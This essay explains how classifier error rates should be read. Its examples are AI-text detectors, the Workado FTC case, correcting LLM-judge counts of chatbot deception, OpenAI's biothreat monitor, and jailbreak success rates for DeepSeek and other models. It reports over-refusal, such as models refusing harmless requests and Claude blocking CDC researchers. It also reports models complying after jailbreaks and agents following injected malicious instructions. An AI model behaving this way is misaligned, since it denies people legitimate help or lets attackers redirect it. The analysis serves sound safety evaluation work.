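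She is right about each page, but both results are for the same version of Pangram, and no such program could do well on both tests. Together they give a recall of 99.8% and, by the rule of three, a false positive rate of at most about 1 in 8,700. If 5% of the essays in a school were AI-written, at least 99.8% of the flags would be correct. If only 1 essay in 1,000 were AI-written, at least 90% of the flags would be correct. These figures hold only for a school where the cheats hand in unedited Gemini output and everyone else writes like the students in PERSUADE.

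Pangram publishes both error rates together elsewhere. The model card for an earlier version, on Pangram's website, gives a false positive rate of 0.01% and a miss rate of 0.93% on 66,855 texts from RAID, a public benchmark for detectors. In the company's own benchmarks, Pangram 4 catches 99.66% of AI texts and flags 0.0041% of human ones, or about 1 in 24,000, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*.

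Bender also finds the zero suspicious, because perfect results often mean something is wrong with the test. For instance, the test texts may have been in the training data. Outsiders can check for this by testing with texts the company did not choose.

### What independent tests found

The largest such check of false positives is in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 random web pages collected before 2022, when almost nobody published AI-written text. Pangram flagged two pages, or about 1 in 10,000, and the 95% interval reaches up to about 1 in 2,750. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that Pangram 4.1 had a false positive rate of 0.00% and a recall of 96.7% on fully AI-written documents. Smaller tests give weaker evidence. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and its competitor GPTZero made no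 mistakes on 200 human and 200 AI texts, but a clean result on 200 human texts is compatible with a false positive rate of 1.5%.

So Pangram's low false positive rate seems to be real, at least for ordinary web pages. Its recall varies much more. The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages were written before 2022 by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Three leading models wrote the AI passages, either from a prompt of a few words or by imitating one of these authors after reading five samples of that author's work.

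| Detector | Human passages flagged (of 495) | Plainly prompted AI passages missed (of 297) | Imitations missed (of 297) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPTZero | 0 | 2 | 32 |
| Originality.ai | 19 | 1 | 53 |

Error rates also vary with the kind of text, the model that wrote it and the language. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction, and it flagged about 10% of the human fiction but only 1% of the blog posts and scientific texts. Pangram missed 25% of the scientific imitations, including 48% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Visokay and colleagues measured a recall of 71% for Pangram 4 on AI texts in languages other than English. Their figures also imply that it caught about 87% of the AI texts in RAID, compared with the 99% that Pangram reports for its earlier version on a sample from the same benchmark. The two tests may have used different parts of RAID.

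Both error rates also depend on what counts as AI-written. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on scientific abstracts. Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. When an AI model lightly edited human abstracts, as many publishers' guidelines allow, Pangram flagged 64% of those from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49% respectively. These flags are correct under a rule that bans all AI use but false positives under one that permits light editing. The same study put AI rewrites through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text, and the detectors then missed more than 96% of them. A student who openly uses AI as the rules allow may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who sets out to cheat. Pangram says that version 4 can tell light polishing from full generation and resists humanizers.

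The choice of which labels count as positive affects the false positive rate even on text written without AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on university application essays from before ChatGPT. Few got the label "AI". Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" counted as a positive, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when low-confidence verdicts also counted.

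### From an error rate to an accusation

Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays, of which 50 are AI-written, with a detector that has 99% recall. It flags 49 or 50 of the AI essays. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9 or 10 of the 950 human essays, so about 84% of its flags are correct. With a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, which Pangram claims for its detector, it flags about 0.1 human essays on average, and about 99.8% of its flags are correct. Pangram says its competitor Turnitin advertises a rate between these two, about 1 in 200.

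| False positive rate | Correct accusations if 50 essays in 1,000 are AI-written | Correct accusations if 1 essay in 1,000 is AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 84% | 9% |
| 1 in 200 | 91% | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 91% |

A student's risk of being falsely accused grows with each essay checked. If errors are independent, an honest student who hands in 40 essays has about a 33% chance of at least one false accusation when the false positive rate is 1 in 100, and 0.4% when it is 1 in 10,000. The errors may not be independent, since a student whose style resembles a chatbot's will probably write that way every time. Even at the lower rate, a university system that checks 190,000 human essays would make about 19 false accusations.

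Applying this arithmetic to "The Blue Fighter" requires knowing what share of comparable stories are AI-written and how often Pangram flags human stories of this kind. Neither number is available. Suppose that 1 comparable story in 100 is AI-written and that recall is 99%. With a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, a flag means about a 99% chance that the story is AI-written. Pangram flagged none of the 165 passages of human fiction in Epoch AI's test, but a sample that small is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 1.8%. At that rate, a flag means about a 36% chance. The true rate is probably much closer to 1 in 10,000, but tests on student essays and web pages cannot establish that for literary fiction from Zimbabwe.

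Some African writers replied to the article that such accusations are mainly made against writers who are not white. Older detectors did have a similar problem. Pangram's website cites a 2023 Stanford study in which several detectors unanimously flagged about one in five essays by non-native English speakers. Pangram flagged none of the 91 essays in that study's data, and none in PERSUADE from any ethnic group or from English learners. This is good evidence against a large bias in student essays, though 91 essays alone could not rule out a false positive rate of 3%.

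The Caine Prize's board looked for other kinds of evidence and let the award stand, according to its statement of 11 November on the prize's *Press* page. Its review included interviews with the author, the judges and the story's first publisher, and an independent investigator analysed the metadata of four drafts, which accounted for up to 27 hours of work. The board found no evidence of generative AI and said that detectors alone are not a reliable basis for determining authorship. Nobody has measured how often a review like this wrongly clears an author or wrongly finds AI use, so its result cannot be converted into a probability and combined with Pangram's result.

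### Workado's 98%

In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98.3% accurate. Workado sold the detector to marketers, students and other writers. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company had not built or tested the underlying model. Two students in Norway had developed it for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its figure from their test on academic text. On other kinds of text, the students' best result was 74.5% accuracy, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

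In replacing a misleading accuracy figure, the FTC's announcement mislabelled the 53.2%, which is recall, as an "accuracy rate" of 53%. It also quoted an official who said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". A coin toss would also flag half of all human texts. If the 74.5% and the 53.2% come from the same test, and half of its texts were human, the model flagged only about 4% of the human texts. It was a poor detector that missed nearly half of the AI-generated texts, but it was clearly better than a coin toss.

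The original figure would have been a poor guide even for academic text. The detector's developers, Sivesind and Winje (2023), report 98.2% accuracy, 99.7% recall and 96.8% precision in *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, that is a false positive rate of 3.3%. In a course where 5% of essays are AI-written, only about 61% of the essays it flagged would be AI-written.

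Workado settled and, according to the FTC's *Decision and Order*, neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order forbids it to make claims about how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence. The terms the FTC lists do not require the company to publish both error rates or the share of test texts that were AI-written. Nobody can work out precision from an accuracy figure without this information.

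### Correcting a count

When a researcher counts flags, the two kinds of error partly cancel out. False positives push the count up and misses push it down. Specificity is one minus the false positive rate, that is, the share of cases without the thing looked for that the classifier correctly leaves alone. The share of all cases that it flags, which is also the denominator in the formula for precision, is

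observed rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = (recall + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for observed rates in medical screening in 1978. It subtracts the false positive rate from the observed rate, then divides the result by recall minus the false positive rate.

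The same correction works for an LLM judge, a language model that grades the outputs of another model. AI companies use such judges because people cannot read millions of conversations. Suppose a judge looks for conversations in which a chatbot deceives its user. It has 90% recall and 99% specificity, and it flags 1.5% of conversations. The true rate is (0.015 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.005 / 0.89, or about 0.56%. In 100,000 conversations:

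| | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 506 | 994 | 1,500 |
| Not flagged | 56 | 98,444 | 98,500 |
| Total | 562 | 99,438 | 100,000 |

A report that "1.5% of conversations were deceptive" would overstate the rate of deception almost threefold, because only a third of the flagged conversations are real cases. The count can still be useful if the error rates are accurate.

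The raw figure can also be too low. False positives and misses cancel out when the true rate equals the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive rate and the miss rate. For this judge, that is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%. The raw figure is too high below that rate and too low above it. If half of all conversations were deceptive, the raw figure would be 45.5%.

### What the correction costs

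In practice nobody knows a judge's recall and specificity exactly. Someone has to estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of cases that people have labelled as well as the judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out how to include the resulting uncertainty. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × s(1 − s)/m₀ + t² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r + s − 1)²

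Here p is the observed rate in n test cases, t is the corrected rate, r is recall and s is specificity. The calibration set has m₁ cases that people labelled positive and m₀ that they labelled negative. Running the judge on more test cases shrinks only the first term, so millions of conversations cannot make up for a small calibration set. Dividing by (r + s − 1)² magnifies all the uncertainty when the judge is poor. If recall and specificity add up to 1, the judge flags positive and negative cases equally often, and no correction can recover the true rate.

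Lee and colleagues first tried the method in simulations, with a judge that had 90% recall and 70% specificity when marking answers as correct. On average, a model with 25% correct answers would score 45%, and one with 95% correct answers would score 87%. They used 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers, and repeated each simulation 10,000 times. The usual 95% confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true value, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors happened to balance. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

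They then used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers. For six older models, the researchers used a random tenth of the human votes for calibration and estimated from the judge's verdicts how often people preferred each model in the rest. Over 100 random splits, the correction brought the average error closer to zero for all six. But the correction left 95% intervals 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

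Anyone with human labels could skip the judge and compute the rate from the labels alone. On Chatbot Arena, this gave a less uncertain estimate than any of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues examined, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the corrected judge did better. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that a judge with equal recall and specificity can improve on its calibration labels only if both are above about 85%. Even a judge with 99% for both improves on them only when the true rate is between about 1% and 99%.

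Unlike several alternatives, the correction does not require the behaviour to be equally common in the calibration set and in the data of interest. Researchers can therefore fill a calibration set with examples of a rare behaviour and still correct a count from ordinary use. However, they have to assume that recall and specificity are the same in both datasets, which may not be true if the calibration examples are unusually blatant. The same applies to the graders that decide whether an attack on a model succeeded.

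### When the behaviour is rarer than the judge's errors

Suppose only 1 conversation in 10,000 is deceptive. The judge with 90% recall and 99% specificity would flag 1.009% of conversations, compared with 1% if none were deceptive. To tell the two situations apart, researchers would need to know the false positive rate to within about a hundredth of a percentage point, which would take about 4 million labelled conversations without deception. In a sample, the share flagged can easily fall below the assumed false positive rate, and the formula then gives a negative number. Such data are compatible with no deception but cannot prove its absence.

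The estimate of 0.56% is shaky because it depends heavily on the classifier's specificity. If specificity were 98.5% instead of 99%, all 1,500 flags could be false, which would make the true rate zero. If it were 99.5%, the true rate would be 1.1%. An error in recall matters much less. With 80% recall instead of 90%, the estimate rises only to 0.63%. If researchers had measured the 99% specificity on 1,000 conversations without deception, the variance formula would give an estimate of 0.56% plus or minus about 0.7 points.

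In *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), Pangram flagged 105 of 32,516 financial analysts' reports from 2023 and 2024, or 0.3%, as containing some AI-generated text. At a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, only about 3 of the 105 flags would be mistakes. At 1 in 200, we would expect about 160 false flags even if no analyst had used AI. Pangram's results on web pages suggest that most of the 105 flags are correct, but that conclusion depends almost entirely on its false positive rate for analysts' reports, which its published tests may not cover.

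For rare behaviour, having people read the flagged cases is usually better. Suppose they check a random 300 of the judge's 1,500 flags and find that 34% are real. Multiplying the observed rate by this precision and dividing by recall gives 0.015 × 0.34 / 0.90, again close to 0.56%. The uncertainty from checking 300 flags is only about 0.1 points either way, much less than from the 1,000 labels above, because the calculation no longer uses specificity. Recall is still hard to measure, because the 56 missed cases are spread over 98,500 unflagged conversations and a random sample of a few hundred would probably contain none. Researchers therefore tend to measure recall on examples they have constructed or already found, which may be easier to detect than the ones the judge misses.

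Comparing two models' observed rates is safer than relying on either rate alone. If the same judge rates both models and makes errors at the same rates on each, subtracting one observed rate from the other largely cancels its false positives. For the judge in this example, a true difference of 1 point appears as 0.89 points.

### How much of the web is AI-written?

In August 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, published *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The study sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The pages were run through Open Pangram, a freely available model that is less accurate than Pangram's commercial detector. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing.

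The estimate is a raw count of flags, but the older snapshots can be used to correct it. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Pew Research Center's methodology treats this as a sign of false positives, partly because the commercial model flagged far fewer. With a false positive rate of 1%, the corrected share is 0.09 / (recall − 0.01). Perfect recall would give 9%. Visokay and colleagues put Open Pangram's recall on fully AI-written English text at about 72.5%, which would give about 13%, though they used their own threshold. At 50% recall, the share would be 18%. The true share is therefore probably higher than Pew's headline figure, since misses lower the count more than false positives raise it.

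False positives matter more for government and university sites. Pew found signs of AI on 9.35% of .com pages and 1.03% of .edu pages in its 2026 samples, a ratio of about 9 to 1. The detector also flagged about 1.07% of .com pages and 0.52% of .edu pages from before ChatGPT. Subtracting these rates raises the ratio to about 16 to 1. But the .edu figure is based on only about 16 flagged pages, about 8 of them probably false positives, so the ratio could easily be much smaller or larger.

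Pew also reported that 35% of pages published since ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI. This figure has a different denominator from the 10%. It covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which 10% to 15% of pages have, and Pew warns that these are not a random subset of the web. Citing the 35% as evidence that a third of the internet is AI-written ignores both the publication period and the restriction to dated pages.

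Visokay and colleagues built the correction into their estimate from the start. They analysed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages and concluded that 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They had set Open Pangram's threshold for a 1% false positive rate on benchmark texts, but on real pages from before 2022 the rate was 4.5% for English-only pages and 28.5% for pages in English and another language. Without a correction, they would have counted more than a quarter of these bilingual pages as AI-written before ChatGPT existed. They could be fairly sure these flags were mistakes, because Pangram 4 flagged none of the 1,593 pages from this period that Open Pangram had flagged in a subsample.

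Recall was harder to measure. The researchers could use old web pages to find false positives but not misses, so they had to rely on benchmarks for recall. They excluded benchmarks containing text from the same source as the detector's training data. Including them would have raised the apparent recall from 72.5% to 89.9% and lowered the estimated share of AI text by roughly a fifth. Recall was only 36% for languages other than English, in a test that left out French, Spanish and Japanese. A second detector, Binoculars, was almost useless on web pages, with recall and specificity adding up to about 1.

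The study's 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% looks very precise given how uncertain the recall is. It is narrow partly because the statistical model assumes that recall on the web is close to recall on the benchmarks. The web data cannot test this assumption, because a low number of flags could result either from the detector missing more AI text or from the web containing less of it.

Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8% for English-only pages, more than three times Pew's 10% for English-language pages a month earlier, although both studies used the same archive and detection model. The correction alone would explain this gap only if recall in Pew's study were about 28%. Part of the gap may come from the choice of pages, because Visokay and colleagues left out those with fewer than 500 characters of text. The threshold probably matters too. Open Pangram flagged 1% of old pages in Pew's study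 and 4.5% of old English-only pages in the other, which suggests that Pew's threshold was stricter and missed more AI text. Running both thresholds on one set of pages would show how much of the difference each choice explains.

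## What does it mean that a model refused or blocked 98.7% of dangerous requests?

In April 2025 OpenAI released two models, o3 and o4-mini, that were better than their predecessors at answering questions about biological threats. As a safeguard, the company also ran a monitor, a second AI system that reads conversations and can block responses about biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI (2025) gave the monitor's recall as 98.7% in the models' system card, the document in which a lab reports its tests at a release. By the next day, the figure was being described as how often the models refuse dangerous requests, which the test did not measure.

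### From 309 conversations to a headline

The number comes from a red-teaming campaign, in which testers tried to provoke harmful output. In about 1,000 hours, they flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. In a simulation by OpenAI, the monitor blocked 305 of these (98.7%) and missed 4.

Conversations in which the models refused to help were presumably not among the 309, since testers had no reason to flag them. The figure therefore measures how well a second safeguard worked after the models had failed to refuse. It doesn't measure how often the models themselves refuse. On OpenAI's long-form questions about biological threats, for example, the release candidates consistently refused all the operational planning steps.

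Gülen (2025) wrote in *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models* that the models "declined to respond to risky prompts 98.7% of the time". This credits the models with the monitor's result. It also refers to risky prompts in general, when the result covers only 309 flagged conversations, each of which can contain many prompts. Gülen also wrote that the testers' 1,000 hours went into developing the monitor, but OpenAI says it used their output to evaluate the monitor. If OpenAI had built the monitor from the same 309 conversations, a high score on them would mean much less.

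CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* correctly credits the monitor, but says that it "successfully blocked 98.7% of risky prompts". Both articles mention that the test was a simulation and that it left out users who try again after a block. Neither reports that the monitor missed 4 of 309 conversations, so readers cannot work out how uncertain the figure is. Both also omit that OpenAI called the test set "challenging", which may make the monitor look worse than it is, because it could well catch a larger share of blatant requests.

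### How much 309 conversations can establish

If the 309 conversations were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for recall would run from about 96.7% to 99.5%. The monitor could therefore miss as few as 1 in 200 such conversations or as many as 1 in 30.

Testers reuse approaches that work, so the conversations were not independent. If they had the same weak correlation as in Kaur's example, 0.1 within groups of 25, they would provide about as much information as 91 independent conversations. The interval would then run from about 94% to 99.7%.

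Two months later, OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke said that for biological misuse neither 99% nor "one in 100,000 performance" would be enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). Four misses in 309 is about 1 in 77. By the rule of three, showing that a monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100,000 dangerous conversations would take about 300,000 independent test conversations with no misses, more than any red team could produce by hand. Heidecke proposed adding human monitoring and enforcement that can act quickly when something gets past the automated system.

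### What the figure leaves out

The test contained no harmless conversations, so it gives neither a false positive rate nor the monitor's precision in use.

The 98.7% also doesn't measure the share of dangerous requests that fail in use. A request succeeds only if the model answers it and the monitor then misses the answer, so the true success rate could be far below 1.3%. But users can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of getting past the monitor, the chance of at least one success would be about 12% after 10 attempts and 73% after 100. Real attempts are not independent. Repeating the same request will probably produce the same result, but someone who learns from each block may succeed much more often than these figures suggest. Repeated blocks also give the company more chances to notice and close the account.

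Later in 2025, OpenAI published both kinds of error for the monitor guarding ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. The monitor's recall was 83.8% and its precision 64.7% on a set of difficult examples, which OpenAI had deliberately filled with borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. Comparing this recall with the earlier 98.7% therefore can't show whether the monitor got better or worse, though someone could easily report the difference as a decline.

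The precision figure implies that about a third of the examples the system flagged were acceptable. If half the set was dangerous, the system flagged about 46% of the acceptable examples. The company said it had favoured recall over precision and that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

OpenAI also tested ChatGPT agent's model without the monitor. On prompts from biologists trying to break its safeguards, 87.9% of responses were safe. If the monitor missed 16.2% of the remaining 12.1%, about 2% of these prompts would get an unsafe answer. This estimate is rough because the two tests used different examples, and a prompt that gets past the model may be more likely than average to get past the monitor too.

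### Refusing harmless requests

To measure over-refusal, test writers add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. OpenAI's example is a request to translate "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish. Test writers might also pair a question about how to kill a neighbour with one about how to kill a frozen computer program. A model that reacts only to alarming words will refuse both, while a good model will refuse only the first.

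Suppose a model refuses 90% of the harmful requests in a paired test and 5% of the harmless ones. To raise its safety score, its developer makes it refuse a random half of the requests it would otherwise answer.

| Version of the model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 5% |
| Also refuses half of the rest at random | 95% | 52.5% |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% |

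The refusal rate for harmful requests rises from 90% to 95%, even though the model is no better at recognising harm. An advertisement that gave only the middle column would make the model appear to improve steadily.

The o3 and o4-mini system card has a similar example. These models cannot make images themselves, but they can pass a request to an image generator or refuse it. OpenAI compared their refusals with those of the older GPT-4o on a set of adversarial prompts and kept its other safeguards running in each case.

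| Model deciding whether to refuse | Unsafe results | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 14% |
| o3 | 2% | 45% |
| o4-mini | 2% | 36% |

For every 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts like these, using o3 instead of GPT-4o would prevent 2 unsafe results and refuse 31 more harmless requests. OpenAI's summary that the models "perform at parity" is therefore nearly right about safety but wrong about refusals of harmless requests. Whether the trade is a good one depends on how much harm an unsafe image can do.

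In OpenAI's standard test of text requests, o3 responded safely to 98–100% of the harmful requests in each category and complied with 84% of the harmless ones. These harmless requests sound unusually alarming, though, so o3 almost certainly refuses far less than 16% of ordinary harmless requests.

Companies sometimes accept over-refusal on purpose. OpenAI says its default for biology questions from the general public "will intentionally err on the side of caution", which means withholding practical details that some legitimate researchers want. This can have serious consequences. The Next Web reported in 2026 that Anthropic's Claude had blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

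### What recent system cards report

Newer OpenAI system cards report scores for "safe completions" instead of refusals. A model that answers a question about a dangerous pathogen with harmless general information has not refused, but its response counts as safe. So a safety score of 95% does not mean the model refused 95% of requests, and a model can become safer while refusing fewer requests.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows how much a model's failure rate depends on the choice of requests. On a set of difficult conversations about harassment, 82.2% of the model's responses were safe, so 17.8% broke the rules. For ordinary use, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of the model's turns would potentially violate the harassment policy. The first rate is more than 300 times the second. OpenAI built the difficult set around cases its existing models had handled badly, while nearly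 all ordinary conversations have nothing to do with harassment. OpenAI warns that the estimate for ordinary use is experimental and can be significantly biased. The estimate also leaves out safeguards other than the model's own training, so the rate users encounter should be lower.

The same card includes a test that counted correct behaviour as a failure. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% for safety on hateful content, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated and traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which do not break its rules. A year earlier, OpenAI had used a translation request as its example of something a model should not refuse.

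Another test in the card, on cybersecurity, mixes legitimate and forbidden requests and gives a single rate of compliance with OpenAI's policy. On requests from real users, this rate fell from 96.4% for GPT-5.4 to 92.8% for GPT-5.5. If refusing a legitimate request counts as a failure, the fall could mean that the new model helps more attackers, refuses more defenders, or both.

OpenAI plotted GPT-6 Astra's safety on harmful requests against its helpfulness on legitimate ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the result as a "Pareto improvement", meaning that the model got better on at least one measure without getting worse on the other. This is much better evidence of progress than a higher safety score alone, because a model cannot achieve it by refusing more requests. OpenAI also warns in the system card that its scores are generally not comparable with those in older cards,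 because the policies, graders and test questions change.

### DeepSeek's 100%

In their system cards, companies usually present refusals as successes. Outside testers more often report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts to get forbidden output that succeed, according to a grader. Many of these attempts are jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals.

In January 2025, Cisco, which sells security software for AI systems, and researchers from the University of Pennsylvania tested R1, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests, and ran a program that searched for a jailbreak for each one. Software checked whether the model had refused, and people verified the successful attacks. The program found a jailbreak for all 50 requests, for less than $50 in total.

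Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts*, wrote in Fortune that the researchers had used 50 common jailbreak prompts and that DeepSeek's R1 "failed every single test". These prompts were actually the harmful requests from which the search for jailbreaks started. Cisco defined its rate as the share of requests for which the program found a jailbreak, so the 100% does not mean that every attempt worked. Cisco's post does not say how many attempts each request took. Cisco added to the confusion by writing that R1 had "failed to block a single harmful prompt".

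The comparison with other models also got less attention than the 100% figure. The figures below add 95% Wilson intervals to the rates in Dyos, Futurism and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*.

| Model | Requests with a successful jailbreak (of 50) | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
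| Meta's Llama 3.1 | 48 | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 36% | 24% to 50% |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 13 | 26% | 16% to 40% |

SecurityWeek correctly reported that R1 was the only model with a 100% rate. But Llama 3.1 resisted only two more requests, a difference that could easily be chance, whereas the gap between R1 and o1-preview is too large for that. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have weakened R1's safeguards. The test offers little support for this, since Llama 3.1 did almost as badly and isn't a cheap reasoning model. Several readers objected in comments on Cisco's post that R1 is an open model, so other companies can download it and add their own safeguards. Their objection is fair for products built on R1, but not for the model as released.

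### The US government's comparison

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a broader comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, quoted the commerce secretary in its announcement as saying that "American AI dominates", but did not give the number of requests, identify the grader or include any reply from DeepSeek.

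NIST also reported that agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from a user's task. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) repeated this ratio, which doesn't show how often either group of agents failed. The rates could have been 12% and 1%, or 96% and 8%. The jailbreak rates of 94% and 8% also happen to differ by a factor of about 12, so readers can easily mistake the two results for one.

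TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gave different figures for jailbreaks, 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. Since the first range excludes NIST's 94%, it probably comes from another part of the evaluation. The article also said that CAISI had run the models on its own computers instead of using the vendors' services. This is almost certainly untrue of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not let the public download them. If CAISI used their makers' services for those two, it may have compared DeepSeek's models alone with American models that had their makers' filters added. That comparison would help a business choose between a downloaded DeepSeek model and an American service, but it would be less useful for judging how well each company had trained its models to refuse.

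### Cisco's 88%

In 2026 Cisco tested ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini with questions about biological weapons. Its researchers got past the safeguards of all three within five turns of conversation, The Next Web reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. According to the article's subheading, attack success rates "hit 88%", which suggests that 88% was the highest of several rates, not an average over the three chatbots. The subheading doesn't include the number of conversations, which chatbot did worst or how the grader defined success. If the worst result came from 25 conversations, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 96%.

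Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, concluded that no model can be completely protected. Her conclusion does not depend on the 88%, because a single verified success per chatbot would support it. The article also describes Claude refusing too much, in the hantavirus case. Both reports can be true, because a model can refuse legitimate scientists who ask directly and still give in to someone who persists.

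### When attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparing two attack success rates supports a conclusion about safety only under two conditions. The underlying quantities must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each test must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). A medical trial that compared three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would fail the first condition, however many patients it had.

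Tests of AI systems often fail it because they count attempts differently. In one study, a new attack had an 89% success rate against a Llama 2 model and an established one had 31%. The new attack counted as successful if the best of 392 responses to a request was harmful, while the old one got a single response. If each response has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in k tries is

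1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 independent attempts succeeds is 98%. The comparison therefore could not show which attack was better. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave another Llama 2 model 160 unmodified requests, 50 times each, and for 83% of the requests at least one response counted as harmful. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model with about 50 tries, although the two studies used different graders.

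Two models that give harmful answers equally often on one try can differ greatly over many. Suppose one model has a 20% chance of giving a harmful answer to each of 100 requests on any try, while another always answers the same 20 and never the other 80. Both have a 20% rate of harmful answers on a single try. After 50 tries at each request, the first model will almost certainly have answered all 100, and the second still only 20. OpenAI dealt with this for GPT-6 Astra by plotting how often the model resisted every attempt against the number of attempts.

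The second condition fails when the "harmful" requests are harmless. In the earlier study of 17 methods, models answered 31% to 52% of the 160 requests without any jailbreak. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. The earlier study had reported a success rate of over 80% in this category as evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were vulnerable.

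Measurement also fails when the grader makes different errors on different models. Suppose two models each give 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, and the grader classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. For the first model, it flags 38 of the harmful responses and 8 of the harmless ones, a measured harmful rate of 46%. For the second, it flags 45 and 15, a measured rate of 60%. The second model looks worse, although the two are equally safe. This is a realistic worry, because other researchers found that graders often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this error with other models. Correcting for the grader's errors therefore requires its recall and false positive rate for each model.

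By these standards, Cisco's 2025 test gives a reasonable comparison of R1 with o1-preview. Cisco tested both models with the same 50 requests and the same search program. Grading errors are very unlikely to explain the difference of 37 requests between them, though they could easily explain the difference of two between R1 and Llama 3.1.

R1 failed to block 100% of harmful requests in Cisco's test, and R1-0528, an updated version, failed to block 94% in CAISI's. These rates do not show that the update made the model safer, because the two tests used different requests and jailbreaking procedures. CAISI's ranking is better evidence because CAISI tested both versions, and it found R1-0528 more secure than R1. But it also found R1-0528 more secure than V3.1, which DeepSeek released later.

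## What does it mean that a model found thousands of software vulnerabilities?

Tests of refusals and jailbreaks produce rates, but a search for software vulnerabilities usually produces a count, and every false positive increases it. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could exploit, whereas an ordinary bug only makes the program misbehave. Each possible vulnerability that an AI model reports is a positive, and somebody has to check whether it is real.

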